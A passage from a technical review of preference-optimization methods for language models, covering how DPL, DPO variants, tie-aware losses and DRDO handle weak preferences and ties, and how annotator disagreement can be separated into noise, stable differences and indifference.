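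The reward model also gave DPL-O's responses a significantly higher average reward than those of each baseline on both datasets. DPL-N's average reward was also significantly higher, except against ORPO on TL;DR (p = 0.94), where DPL-N won 58.9% of prompts but had almost the same average reward. These tests measure variation between prompts, not how much the results would change if the same method were trained again with a different random seed.

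### Spread in scores and disagreement between people

The "diversity" in Diverse Preference Learning is mostly variation between pairs. Some pairs have scores far apart and others close together, and on TL;DR annotators made some comparisons with more confidence than others. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that the true distribution of human preferences is unknown, and assume that GPT-4's scores approximate it.

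But one judge's scores cannot show how much people disagree. If GPT-4 gives both responses to a prompt an 8, readers may have no preference between them, or half may strongly prefer the short answer and the other half the detailed one. In both cases, DPL trains the model to imitate whichever response the dataset lists as chosen. A large difference in scores doesn't show that people agree either, because GPT-4 may score one response much higher even when many people would prefer the other.

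Confidence on TL;DR does come from people, but usually from only one person per pair. An annotator may be unsure because the summaries are equally good, because the post is confusing, or because the two summaries have different strengths. Being unsure for any of these reasons is not the same as disagreeing with another annotator. Stiennon and colleagues collected several labels for some comparisons, since 10 to 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool. Nath and colleagues did not use this overlap to check whether low confidence predicts disagreement.

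They also did not flip any labels or corrupt any scores to see how DPL's performance changes with the amount of noise. The weights offer some protection, since a mistaken ranking of 9 over 8 has little effect when both responses are good. A mistaken score is more harmful. If GPT-4 gives a good answer a 3 and a worse one a 9, DPL trains on that pair with all three weights at their maximum. The claim that DPL is robust to diverse annotations therefore rests on its performance on data with varied scores, without a test in which the disagreement or the error rate is known.

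### Other methods with the same name or initials

Diverse Preference Learning shares the initials DPL with distributional preference learning, a different method that trains a reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution can indicate that preferences vary for reasons missing from the data. Diverse Preference Learning trains the language model itself and produces no such distribution.

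The full name is not unique either. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* is about the variety of a model's outputs, which RLHF and DPO tend to reduce. It attributes this reduction to the KL penalty and proposes Soft Preference Learning, which weights the penalty's entropy and cross-entropy terms separately. That method changes how varied a policy's responses are, whereas Nath and colleagues' DPL changes how much each labelled pair contributes to training.

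## Weak preferences and ties

Diverse Preference Learning (DPL) gives the contrast between two responses zero weight when both score in the same band, so the model never learns which of two nearly equal responses is better. Other methods try to use these pairs, but papers on the subject often treat four different situations as the same.

In a weak preference, the annotator thinks one response is slightly better, for example because two summaries are both accurate but one reads more smoothly. In a tie, the annotator thinks neither is better. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from UltraFeedback in which two responses say that Ninette de Valois worked in ballet and founded the Royal Ballet. GPT-4 scored both 8.5. One also states "Confidence: 95%", and the training set labels that one as chosen.

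An annotator's low confidence is different from the policy's own uncertainty. An annotator comparing two proofs they can't follow will be unsure, even if one is right and the other wrong. The policy may give a right and a wrong answer to a sum the same probability, although any annotator would pick the right one immediately.

*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by DPL's lead author, defines a pair as non-deterministic if the true probability of preferring either response is about ½. It warns against confusing this with the policy's confidence and treats flipped labels as a separate problem. The definition doesn't distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly split one.

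Ties are common. Guo and colleagues found equal scores in 17.0% of UltraFeedback's 383,000 pairs and in 12.1% of a widely used version with one pair per prompt. Users declared a tie 29.4% of the time in a set of Chatbot Arena conversations, where that option is available. When annotators have to choose one response, the labels don't show which pairs were ties.

DPO treats a tie as an ordinary pair. If d is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the strength of DPO's update is proportional to σ(−d). This factor is ½ when d = 0, so DPO pushes two equally good responses apart. The factor is small only when the policy already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, which contradicts Nath and colleagues' argument that DPO learns little from ties because the factor is small when the rewards are equal. The effect of an arbitrary label can cancel out only if a similar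 pair has the opposite label.

### Dropping the pair

The simplest option is to discard close pairs, on the assumption that they contain nothing useful. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that Meta did this for Llama 3, keeping only pairs where the chosen response was better or significantly better. For Qwen2, a reward model picked the best and worst of several responses.

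Chen and colleagues tested the effect of including ties in DPO training data. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality metric. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one labelled as chosen. They also trained a model on TL;DR summarization. In both tasks, DPO performed best when trained on clear pairs alone. Adding ties lowered performance but kept the policy closer to the reference model.

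The model trained only on clear pairs predicted a near-certain preference for one translation in most held-out ties, a problem that these performance scores don't measure. Its reward differences on those ties had a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 13.2. A difference of 13.2 corresponds to a modelled preference of more than 99.999%.

### Soft labels

A soft label replaces "this response won" with the probability q that it would win. The loss becomes

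−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d),

which is smallest at d = log( q/(1 − q) ). The best reward difference is 0 for q = 0.5, 0.41 for q = 0.6 and 1.39 for q = 0.8. It is infinite only when q = 1, so soft labels remove the unbounded gap that DPO and the reference-free losses share. (Label smoothing uses the same formula with a constant q to allow for mistakes.) Chen and colleagues derive the same target for the ideal DPO policy, although their equation for the reward difference has an extra factor of β.

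The method assumes that q is a real probability. Getting one from scores of 9 and 8 requires a rule for converting a one-point difference into a probability. An annotator's confidence is a poor substitute. If the annotator who could not follow the two proofs reports being 60% sure, a soft label trains the model to rank a correct proof barely above a wrong one.

For exact ties, q is 0.5. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* proposes keeping tied pairs and either choosing the winner at random or entering each pair twice, once in each direction. The two entries together have the loss −log σ(d) − log σ(−d), which is lowest at d = 0. This is meant to reduce the influence of irrelevant features. For example, if two equally good answers differ in length, the tie is evidence that length should not affect the reward. The training set still needs clear preferences, because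 a model cannot learn what makes a response good from ties alone.

The losses in performance that Chen and colleagues found may not contradict this proposal. They measured performance on the training task or a closely related one, where a model may gain from a feature that fails elsewhere. They also labelled each tied translation pair in only one direction.

### Margins scaled by strength

DPO with an offset (ODPO) uses the difference in scores as a margin. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the loss is

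−log σ(d − Δ),

where Δ depends on the scores of the two responses. In the DPO example, d was 0.3 and the loss 0.554. With Δ = 1, the loss rises to 1.10 and the update becomes about 57% stronger. This assumes that a one-point difference means the same thing for every prompt and at every point on the scale.

A margin makes strong preferences count for more, but it does not limit how strongly the policy learns weak ones. When Δ is zero, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards widens. In Guo and colleagues' test on UltraFeedback without ties, ODPO ranked 76.8% of held-out pairs correctly and DPO 76.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

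### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

The last option is to give ties their own probability. Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model, both more than fifty years old, do this.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge cannot perceive a difference smaller than some threshold h. The probabilities are then

p(chosen wins) = σ(d − h),

p(tie) = (e²ʰ − 1) × σ(d − h) × σ(−d − h).

The Rao–Kupper formula for a win is the same as SimPO's, with h in place of the target margin m. When the two rewards are equal and m = 0.5, SimPO's two winning probabilities add up to 76%. In the Rao–Kupper model, the remaining 24% is the probability of a tie.

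Roger Davidson (1970) wanted to keep a property that the threshold breaks: in the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of winning against losing are always eᵈ. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. This gives

p(chosen wins) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ + 2ν e^(−d/2)),

p(tie) = 2ν e^(−d/2) × p(chosen wins),

where ν sets how common ties are. Chen and colleagues chose h = log 3 ≈ 1.10 and ν = 1, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. The models then give these probabilities, in percent:

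| Reward difference d | Rao–Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25, 50, 25 | 25, 50, 25 |
| 1 | 48, 42, 11 | 39, 47, 14 |
| 3 | 87, 11, 2 | 67, 30, 3 |

Chen and colleagues extend DPO by putting its implicit rewards into these formulas. The loss is −log p(chosen wins) for a clear pair and −log p(tie) for a tied one. Clear pairs push d up, and tied pairs pull it toward zero from either side. For a tied pair at d = 3, the Rao–Kupper version (DPO-RK) pulls d toward zero with a strength of 0.85, compared with 0.32 for the Davidson version (DPO-D).

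Trained on the data that had made DPO worse, both versions performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the reference model. They were also better at telling ties from wins. These are the results on held-out translations with β = 0.1, where each tie-aware model uses its own formula to classify pairs and the two DPO models use the Rao–Kupper one:

| Training | Standard deviation of d on ties | Clear pairs classified correctly | Ties classified correctly |
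|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 13.2 | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, with ties | 4.8 | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| DPO-RK, with ties | 1.3 | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| DPO-D, with ties | 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.9% |

These ties all came from automatic scores, not from people's judgments. In translation, two outputs counted as a tie if their BLEURT scores were similar. On TL;DR, Chen and colleagues first trained a model with DPO and then, for each prompt, labelled the pair with the smallest reward difference as a tie. These pairs made up about 15% of the data, and people may have had clear preferences about them even though the model's rewards were close.

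In the 2025 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues also report improvements over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. Chen's slides explain that these experiments again define ties differently. In the new translation test, two responses tied if different metrics ranked them differently. For school mathematics problems, the ties were random pairs from prompts where all eight sampled solutions were correct. The mathematics ties are the most convincing because both solutions are correct.

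### TODO's version

Guo and colleagues arrived at the Rao–Kupper loss separately and named their method TODO, for Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and on human-labelled Chatbot Arena data, with and without ties, and measured how often each model ranked clear held-out pairs correctly (in percent):

| | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Chatbot Arena, no ties | Chatbot Arena, 17% ties |
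|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.4 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 76.3 |
| SimPO | 77.8 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| TODO | 77.2 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 78.5 |

UltraFeedback's test set had 1,500 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points. TODO and SimPO scored about the same on it when the data included ties, even though SimPO has no loss for ties. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores conversations, adding ties to UltraFeedback lowered DPO's score from 5.94 to 5.55 and raised TODO's from 5.85 to 5.96.

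TODO's threshold h is too low for a tie ever to be the most likely outcome, which requires h above log 2 ≈ 0.69. Guo and colleagues recommend h = 0.5, but the results above match their runs with h = 0.1, where even two responses with equal rewards have only a 5% chance of tying. Raising h to 1.2 made training diverge in three of the four settings. TODO's gains therefore come from pulling the rewards of tied responses together during training, without the model ever predicting a tie.

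### Ties without a reference model

Both tie formulas depend only on d, so a reference-free method could use them with its own reward. But equal rewards preserve the reference model's ratio between two responses' probabilities only under DPO, which explains why adding ties keeps DPO's policy close to its starting model. Under CPO, a tie would make the two responses equally likely, even if one were longer. Under SimPO, it would equalise their average log-probabilities. Neither would keep the policy near its starting model.

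### Direct Reward Distillation and policy-Optimization

Direct Reward Distillation and policy-Optimization (DRDO), by Nath and colleagues, doesn't use a reference model, but it learns the strength of each preference from a separate reward model. Training has two stages.

The first stage trains the reward model on the labelled pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, plus a small fine-tuning term on the chosen response to help it generalise. Its weights are then frozen. The second stage trains the policy, which has an extra output layer that predicts a reward for each response. Write r* for the reward model's score and r̂ for the policy's prediction. The loss is

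L_DRDO = ( r*(x, y⁺) − r*(x, y⁻) − ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) ) )² − w (1 − p)ᵏ log( π(y⁺ | x) / (1 − π(y⁻ | x)) ),

where

p = σ( log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) )

is the policy's own confidence that the chosen response is better. Nath and colleagues set w to 0.1 and k to 2.

The squared term is a regression on reward differences. If the reward model scores the responses 2.0 and 1.2 while the policy predicts 0.5 and 0.1, the differences are 0.8 and 0.4 and the squared error is 0.16. A weak preference has a small target and a tie has a target near zero, so the optimal difference is finite. Adding 10 to both of the reward model's scores would not change the squared term, so DRDO learns how strongly one response is preferred but not how good either response is on its own.

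This regression can affect the probabilities of the responses only by changing the internal representations that both outputs share. The policy could match every reward difference through the extra layer, which it no longer needs after training, without changing the text it generates. e-DPO, the method of *Robust Preference Optimization Through Reward Model Distillation*, instead regresses DPO's implicit reward on the reward model's differences, so fitting the target changes the probabilities. But e-DPO needs a reference model, and Nath and colleagues ran it with three reward models.

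### The focal weight

The other part of the loss has a weight of (1 − p)ᵏ, which Nath and colleagues borrow from focal loss, a method that gives hard examples more weight when training a classifier. With k = 2, the weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.9. DPO's update also shrinks as the policy becomes more confident, but only in proportion to 1 − p, with p computed from DPO's implicit rewards. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, DPO's factor falls 5-fold and DRDO's falls 25-fold.

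DRDO thus gives more weight to pairs the policy ranks with low confidence than to those it ranks with high confidence. Many noise-robust losses do the reverse, because low confidence may be a sign that the label is arbitrary or wrong. The extra weight helps when annotators have a clear preference that the policy has not yet learned, but when they have no preference, it trains the policy harder on an arbitrary label. DRDO treats both cases the same way because p depends only on the policy, not on how strongly anyone preferred the response.

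The policy also counts as unsure only when it gives the two responses nearly equal log-probabilities, because p uses the log-probabilities of whole responses. The pair in the DPO example has log-probabilities of −40 and −45, so p is 0.993 and the weight is 0.00004. If the labels were reversed, the weight would be 0.99. The log-probabilities of long responses often differ by much more than 5, which puts the weight very close to 0 or 1.

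The formula also has a sign error. Dividing by 1 − π(y⁻ | x) adds log(1 − π(y⁻ | x)) to the loss, a term that falls as the rejected response becomes more likely. Multiplying instead would give the intended penalty. The error hardly matters for ordinary responses because 1 − π(y⁻ | x) is almost exactly 1, as in DPL's penalty.

The weight pushes the rejected response down, because the policy can lower the loss by raising p. Nath and colleagues omit this effect from their gradient analysis, arguing that it is small. But for a chosen response with a log-probability of −40 and p = 0.5, it is 40 times as large as the part of the gradient they keep. Unless the code blocks gradients through p, this effect supplies nearly all of the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses.

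### High- and low-confidence pairs from TL;DR

To test DRDO on weak preferences, Nath and colleagues trained Phi-3-Mini on different parts of TL;DR. One split had about 10,000 pairs in the upper half for both annotator confidence and edit distance between the summaries. The other had about 10,000 in the lower half for both. They left out pairs that were high on one measure and low on the other, so the splits are not true halves of the dataset. GPT-4o then compared the models' summaries of 1,000 CNN/Daily Mail articles, with the human-written summary as a guide. DRDO won these shares of the comparisons:

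| Training pairs | Against DPO | Against e-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence, high edit distance | 79.1% | 80.9% |
| Low confidence, low edit distance | 79.8% | 79.0% |
| All | 80.8% | 78.3% |

If DRDO were especially good at learning from weak preferences, its lead should be larger on the low-confidence pairs. Its lead over DPO is 0.7 points larger on those pairs, and its lead over e-DPO is 1.9 points smaller, each with a standard error of about 1.3 points. The experiment shows that DRDO has a general advantage, but not that this advantage is greater on weak preferences.

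Nath and colleagues' high- and low-confidence splits may not separate strong from weak preferences at all. Stiennon and colleagues' nine-point scale runs from certainty about one summary to certainty about the other, with doubt in the middle. Nath and colleagues treat it as a scale from low to high confidence and don't describe converting the values. They report a mean of 5.01 for all pairs, 7.31 for the high split and 2.67 for the low split, so the two splits are almost equally far from the midpoint of 5. Raw scale values would produce this pattern. In that case, the "low-confidence" annotators were often sure of their choice but preferred the other summary, and the splits differ mainly in edit distance.

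The size of DRDO's lead is also uncertain. In separate comparisons, the human-written summaries beat DRDO's 52.8% of the time and DPO's 58.5%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those figures imply that DRDO should beat DPO in about 56% of direct comparisons, rather than the 80% observed. The direct comparisons used a different prompt, which included the human summary, and this may have favoured DRDO. On AlpacaEval, with both models trained on UltraFeedback, DRDO beat DPO 61.6% of the time without a correction for length. On UltraFeedback, it won up to 88% of comparisons, but the judge was the reward model that DRDO was trained to imitate.

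### Which part of DRDO helps

Nath and colleagues removed each part of the loss in turn and had GPT-4o compare the results on 40 prompts. The full method won on 34 prompts (85%) against the version without the regression and on 36 (90%) against the version without the contrast. Both parts seem to help, but a difference of two prompts is too small to show which matters more. The full method also beat IPO on 26 of the 40 prompts, but that could be due to chance, and the two had the same average score.

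The DRDO researchers chose k = 2 after trying 0, 1, 2 and 5, and found that higher values tended to destabilise training. In a test on 40 UltraFeedback prompts, DRDO with k = 2 beat the SFT model 33 times, compared with 31 for DPO and 24 for DRDO with k = 5. DRDO also moved much further from the SFT model than DPO did. After 400 steps, its KL divergence per token was 1.63, compared with 0.44 for DPO with β = 0.1.

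Nath and colleagues acknowledge that low confidence or equal rewards can reflect differing views, but they designed DRDO for variation in preference strength. Its single reward model gives each response one score, and neither the regression nor the focal weight represents differences between people.

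## What annotator disagreement means and what the labels reveal

An even split between two responses has three possible explanations. The annotators may have answered at random, because they were careless or found the comparison too hard. They may differ in stable ways, so that the same people would make the same choices again. Or they may have had no preference and picked a response only because they had to. Training should average out random answers, stable differences may call for different responses to different users, and a pair on which annotators have no preference is a tie. DPO and the reference-free losses get the same labels in all three cases.

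*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives simple examples of the last two. If the question is which season is best, some people prefer the answer "fall" and others prefer "summer". If the question is what the capital of France is, nobody has much reason to prefer "Paris is the capital" to "The capital is Paris".

### How often annotators disagree, and about what

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied disagreement in two datasets that have several labels per pair. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could call either response slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the responses in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference in an annotator's scores as a slight preference and anything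 larger as a significant one. They also restored the pairs with high disagreement that the published version of HelpSteer2 had left out.

A pair of responses counts as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

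These rates alone don't show that people want different things. Suppose all annotators strongly prefer the same response but pick the other one by mistake 10% of the time. Four annotators will then disagree on 34% of pairs, and three on 27%. The two datasets' rates are also hard to compare, because a pair with more annotators has more chances of a dissenting vote.

To find out what the disagreements were about, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of them then independently classified 50 more pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so these percentages of diverging pairs add up to more than 100:

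| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20 | 22 |
| Length | 38 | 44 |
| Format | 20 | 32 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Complexity | 10 | 10 |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16 | 0 |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4 | 4 |
| Answer against refusal | 5 | 4 |
| One refusal against another | 20 | 0 |
| Errors in a response | 14 | 24 |

Response length was the most common cause of disagreement. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Annotators tend to favour longer answers overall, but they often disagree about how much detail they want. They can also disagree when an unclear task has two reasonable readings. When a user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one response described itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt.

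Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences influence more than 75% of the disagreements, and that treating disagreement as simple noise is a mistake. Drawing on this finding, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does not interpret the scale it fits to preference data as a measure of annotation noise.

The three researchers who classified the disagreements agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators, so they may have attributed a disagreement to length when the dissenting annotator had misread a response. Even an annotator who did choose by length might choose differently the next day. The taxonomy is good evidence that diverging pairs usually contain something to disagree about, but weaker evidence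 that the same people would disagree again.

### How reward models score these pairs

A reward model could in principle signal disagreement by giving the two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on the majority label for each pair and others on every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated helpfulness scores. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them saw a tie. When annotators had significant preferences in both directions, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreed winners than to the gap for ties.

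They also tested whether a small gap could identify diverging pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The standard reward models, including two much larger ones from other developers, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every label instead of the majority label made little difference.

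Models that predict a spread did better. One predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward, fitted to the proportions of annotators who chose a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. Its AUROC was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and it picked the preferred response about as often as the standard models. Another predicts how often annotators will give a response each score from 1 to 5, and flags responses likely to get both 1s and 5s. Its AUROC was 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Even this model would misorder more than a third of such comparisons. A predicted spread also doesn't separate stable differences from random ones, because each annotator in the training data judged a pair only once.

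Language-model judges also tend to pick a winner when annotators disagree. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs, compared with 73.1% of pairs with an agreed winner and 42.6% of agreed ties. When people disagreed about whether a model should have answered or refused, the judge favoured the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A win rate based on such pairs partly measures the judge's own preference on questions where people disagree.

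For 150 pairs, Padmakumar and colleagues asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response. A standard reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer and at 0.57 when it had several. Such estimates can help find contested pairs with only a few annotators. But an estimate of five out of ten could mean either that people have opposite tastes or that they would all be guessing.

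### Three populations behind one vote

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that one forced choice per anonymous annotator cannot separate these cases. In their model, each annotator has a fixed chance of preferring the first response, of preferring the second, and of having no preference. Score these outcomes +1, −1 and 0. An annotator's average score, if they could judge the pair afresh many times, is their lean. Three quantities then describe the population's view of a pair:

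- D, the average direction, is the mean lean over all annotators.
- P, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of the lean between annotators.
- N is the average chance that an annotator has no preference.

If annotators have to choose, the model assumes that those without a preference toss a fair coin. The expected share of votes for the first response is then

(1 + D)/2.

Neither P nor N appears in this formula, so a 50–50 vote shows only that D is 0. It fits all three explanations equally well. If everyone has a preference but it changes at random each time, P and N are both 0. If half the population always prefers the first response and half always prefers the second, P is 1 and N is 0. If nobody has a preference, P is 0 and N is 1.

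Saravanan and colleagues also work out exactly which combinations fit a given vote. P and N can take any non-negative values that satisfy

N ≤ 1 − |D| and P ≤ 1 − N − D².

The proof first shows that no population can break these limits, and then builds a population for every combination within them.

1. An annotator who has no preference with probability a can have a lean of at most 1 − a in either direction. Averaging over annotators gives |D| ≤ 1 − N.
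2. Since the lean is between −1 and 1, its square is never larger than its absolute value, so the average square is at most 1 − N. The variance P is the average square minus D², which gives the other limit.
3. If all annotators are identical, with lean D and probability N of having no preference, P is 0.
4. P reaches its maximum if every annotator is completely consistent. A share (1 − N + D)/2 always prefers the first response, a share (1 − N − D)/2 always prefers the second, and the remaining share N never has a preference.
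5. Mixing the populations from steps 3 and 4 leaves D and N unchanged, and the right proportions give any value of P in between.

In a 70–30 vote, for example, D is 0.4, N can be anything from 0 to 0.6, and P can be as high as 0.84. Every annotator might pick the first response 70% of the time, or 70% of them might always prefer it and 30% never do. It could also be that 40% always prefer it, while the other 60% have no preference and split evenly when they have to choose.

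More labels of the same kind make the estimate of D more precise but don't help distinguish these populations. The votes have the same distribution under any two of them, so any rule that uses the votes to tell the two apart has error rates that add up to 1. The rule must therefore be wrong at least half the time for one of the two populations.

A single person's labels can be ambiguous in a similar way. *Users as Annotators* (2025) compares a fully attentive user who favours one model's responses 60% of the time with a user who always favours them when attentive, but is attentive only 20% of the time and guesses otherwise. Both pick that model 60% of the time. Telling them apart requires a way to estimate each annotator's reliability.

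### Asking twice and allowing "no preference"

Asking the same person twice reveals persistent disagreement. Score each label +1 or −1. The product of two labels is −1 when they differ and +1 when they match, so the disagreement rate is half of 1 minus the average product. For two different people, the average product is D × D. For two independent answers from the same person, it is the average squared lean, which is D² + P. Therefore

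disagreement between people = (1 − D²)/2,

disagreement within a person = (1 − D² − P)/2.

The difference is P/2. If people contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another, none of the disagreement is persistent.

Allowing annotators to answer "no preference" reveals N, which is just the share who give that answer. D is the share who prefer the first response minus the share who prefer the second. This option doesn't reveal P, and repeated forced choices don't reveal N, so separating all three explanations takes both kinds of data. For a 50–50 vote, the extreme populations would produce these results:

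| Population | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | "No preference" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Stable split | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Real populations will be mixtures. Suppose that 40% of annotators always prefer the first response, 20% always prefer the second, 20% don't read carefully and answer at random, and 20% have no preference. If everyone must choose, the first response gets 60% of the votes, so D is 0.2. Two different people disagree 48% of the time. Only the careless and indifferent annotators, who make up 40% of the population, contradict themselves, and they do so half the time, so the within-person disagreement rate is 20%. The difference between the two rates is 28 points, which gives P = 0.56.

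The indifferent 20% would choose a "no preference" option if they had one, so N is 0.2. The variance of the forced labels is 1 − D² = 0.96. Subtracting 0.56 for persistent disagreement and 0.20 for missing preferences leaves 0.20, which in this population is the share that answers at random.

Under the same formula, an ordinary agreement rate is compatible with very different levels of persistent disagreement. InstructGPT's annotators disagreed with each other 27.4% of the time. Average persistent disagreement would be about 0.55 if they never contradicted themselves, but 0 if they contradicted themselves as often as they contradicted each other. MultiPref allowed ties, so its labels contain information about N, but four different people judged each pair and none of them judged it twice.

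Measuring P for one pair takes many labels. Saravanan and colleagues' method sorts pairs into three groups by whether P and N exceed set thresholds. If the true values are at least 0.13 from the thresholds, as in their simulation, their guarantee of 95% reliability for a single pair requires about 36,000 ordinary labels, 9,000 repeated pairs of labels and 570 labels that allow abstention. These are worst-case bounds, and far fewer labels may be enough in practice, but no preference dataset has close to this many labels per pair.

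Estimating the average over a whole dataset requires much less labeling. If two people each labeled the same 1,000 pairs and one of them labeled them again later, the disagreement rates in the example would give the gap a standard error of about 2 points and average P a standard error of about 0.04. This would show how much of a dataset's disagreement is persistent, but not which pairs it comes from.

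Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data built from the populations in their proofs. They generated 360 pairs with identical distributions of forced votes. A third had little persistent disagreement and few missing preferences, a third had high persistent disagreement, and a third had many missing preferences. Each pair had 512 ordinary labels and between 2 and 64 of each additional kind. Only repeats and abstention together reliably identified all three groups. The rule that used only ordinary labels put every pair in the first group, so the design guaranteed its accuracy of one third. The simulation confirms the algebra but doesn't show how much real disagreement is persistent.

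### When the assumptions fail

People may remember their first answer and repeat it. In the mixed population above, if this halved how often people disagreed with themselves, from 20% to 10%, the estimate of P would rise from 0.56 to 0.76, and carelessness would be mistaken for stable taste. Waiting longer before asking again would help, but it would also give people time to change their minds.

Forced choices may not be fair coin tosses. If nobody has a preference but 80% of people pick the longer response when they have to choose, the 80–20 vote looks like a clear preference. Saravanan and colleagues show that the labels then reveal only D + cN, where c is the bias of the forced choices, from −1 to 1. If c is unknown, even the direction of the average preference is uncertain. They call the fair coin the most favourable case for ordinary labels.

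Indifferent annotators can also distort the repeated labels if they favor one position. If they always click the response on the left, and the left–right order varies between annotators but stays the same when an annotator repeats a comparison, they will never contradict themselves. The formula will then count their habit as persistent disagreement. Swapping the order the second time would reveal the habit.

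Even if P is correct, it doesn't explain why annotators disagree. They may have different values, or they may have read the instructions differently and stuck to their readings. N likewise combines ties, refusals to judge, and pairs that people find impossible to compare. Separate answer options would distinguish these three cases.

### Choosing among three responses

If disagreement is persistent, the next step is to find out which kinds of people make up the population. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that this needs "ternary preferences", meaning a choice among three responses. In TODO, Guo and colleagues use the same term for comparing two responses and recording a win, a tie or a loss.

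Chidambaram and colleagues describe each response by a list of features, such as relevance and style, and each person by the weight they give each feature. A person's reward for a response is the weighted sum of its features. Suppose half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the same weights with opposite signs. If the first half prefers one response to another with probability σ(s), where s is the difference between the rewards they give the two responses, the second half does so with probability σ(−s) = 1 − σ(s). The average is ½ for every pair, whether the two halves have intense preferences, mild ones or none.

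A third response can break the symmetry. Take a formal, a neutral and a casual answer, and suppose that half the population gives them rewards of 2, 0 and −2 while the other half gives them −2, 0 and 2. Every pairwise vote is 50–50. If each person instead picks a favourite from all three, with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, the shares are:

| Population | Formal | Neutral | Casual |
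|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers formal | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Prefers casual | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| Half of each | 44.1% | 11.7% | 44.1% |
| No preference | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The neutral answer's low share shows that annotators are split. Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from econometrics. If infinitely many people each choose one of three or more options, without ranking the rest, their choices are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that responses vary enough in every feature, that people's weights are unrelated to which prompts and responses they see, and that the distribution of weights doesn't have extremely heavy tails.

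The result depends on the assumed formula for how people choose. One choice among three per person can show that opposing preferences exist, but not whether they belong to different people. If everyone liked formal answers on some days and casual ones on others, the shares would be the same 44–12–44 as with a stable split between people. Distinguishing the two cases requires asking the same person twice.

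The alternative is to collect many two-way comparisons from each person. Each person must make at least as many sufficiently varied comparisons as the reward model has features, and a realistic model has a great many. Chidambaram and colleagues' proof also assumes that we know the person's exact probability of choosing each response, and one answer per comparison is not enough to determine that probability.

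They tested the value of a third option with simulated users who picked the phrase that best matched their personality. There were three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each user made a single choice. Their method, EM-DPO, starts with several copies of the SFT model. It estimates how likely each user is to belong to each group from how well each copy predicts that user's choices, retrains the copies with those probabilities as weights, and repeats. It still uses a reference model. These are the percentages of test pairs ranked correctly, using the best copy for each personality:

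| | Personality A | Opposite of A | Personality C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO, choice of two | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO, choice of three | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Separate DPO models, personality known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

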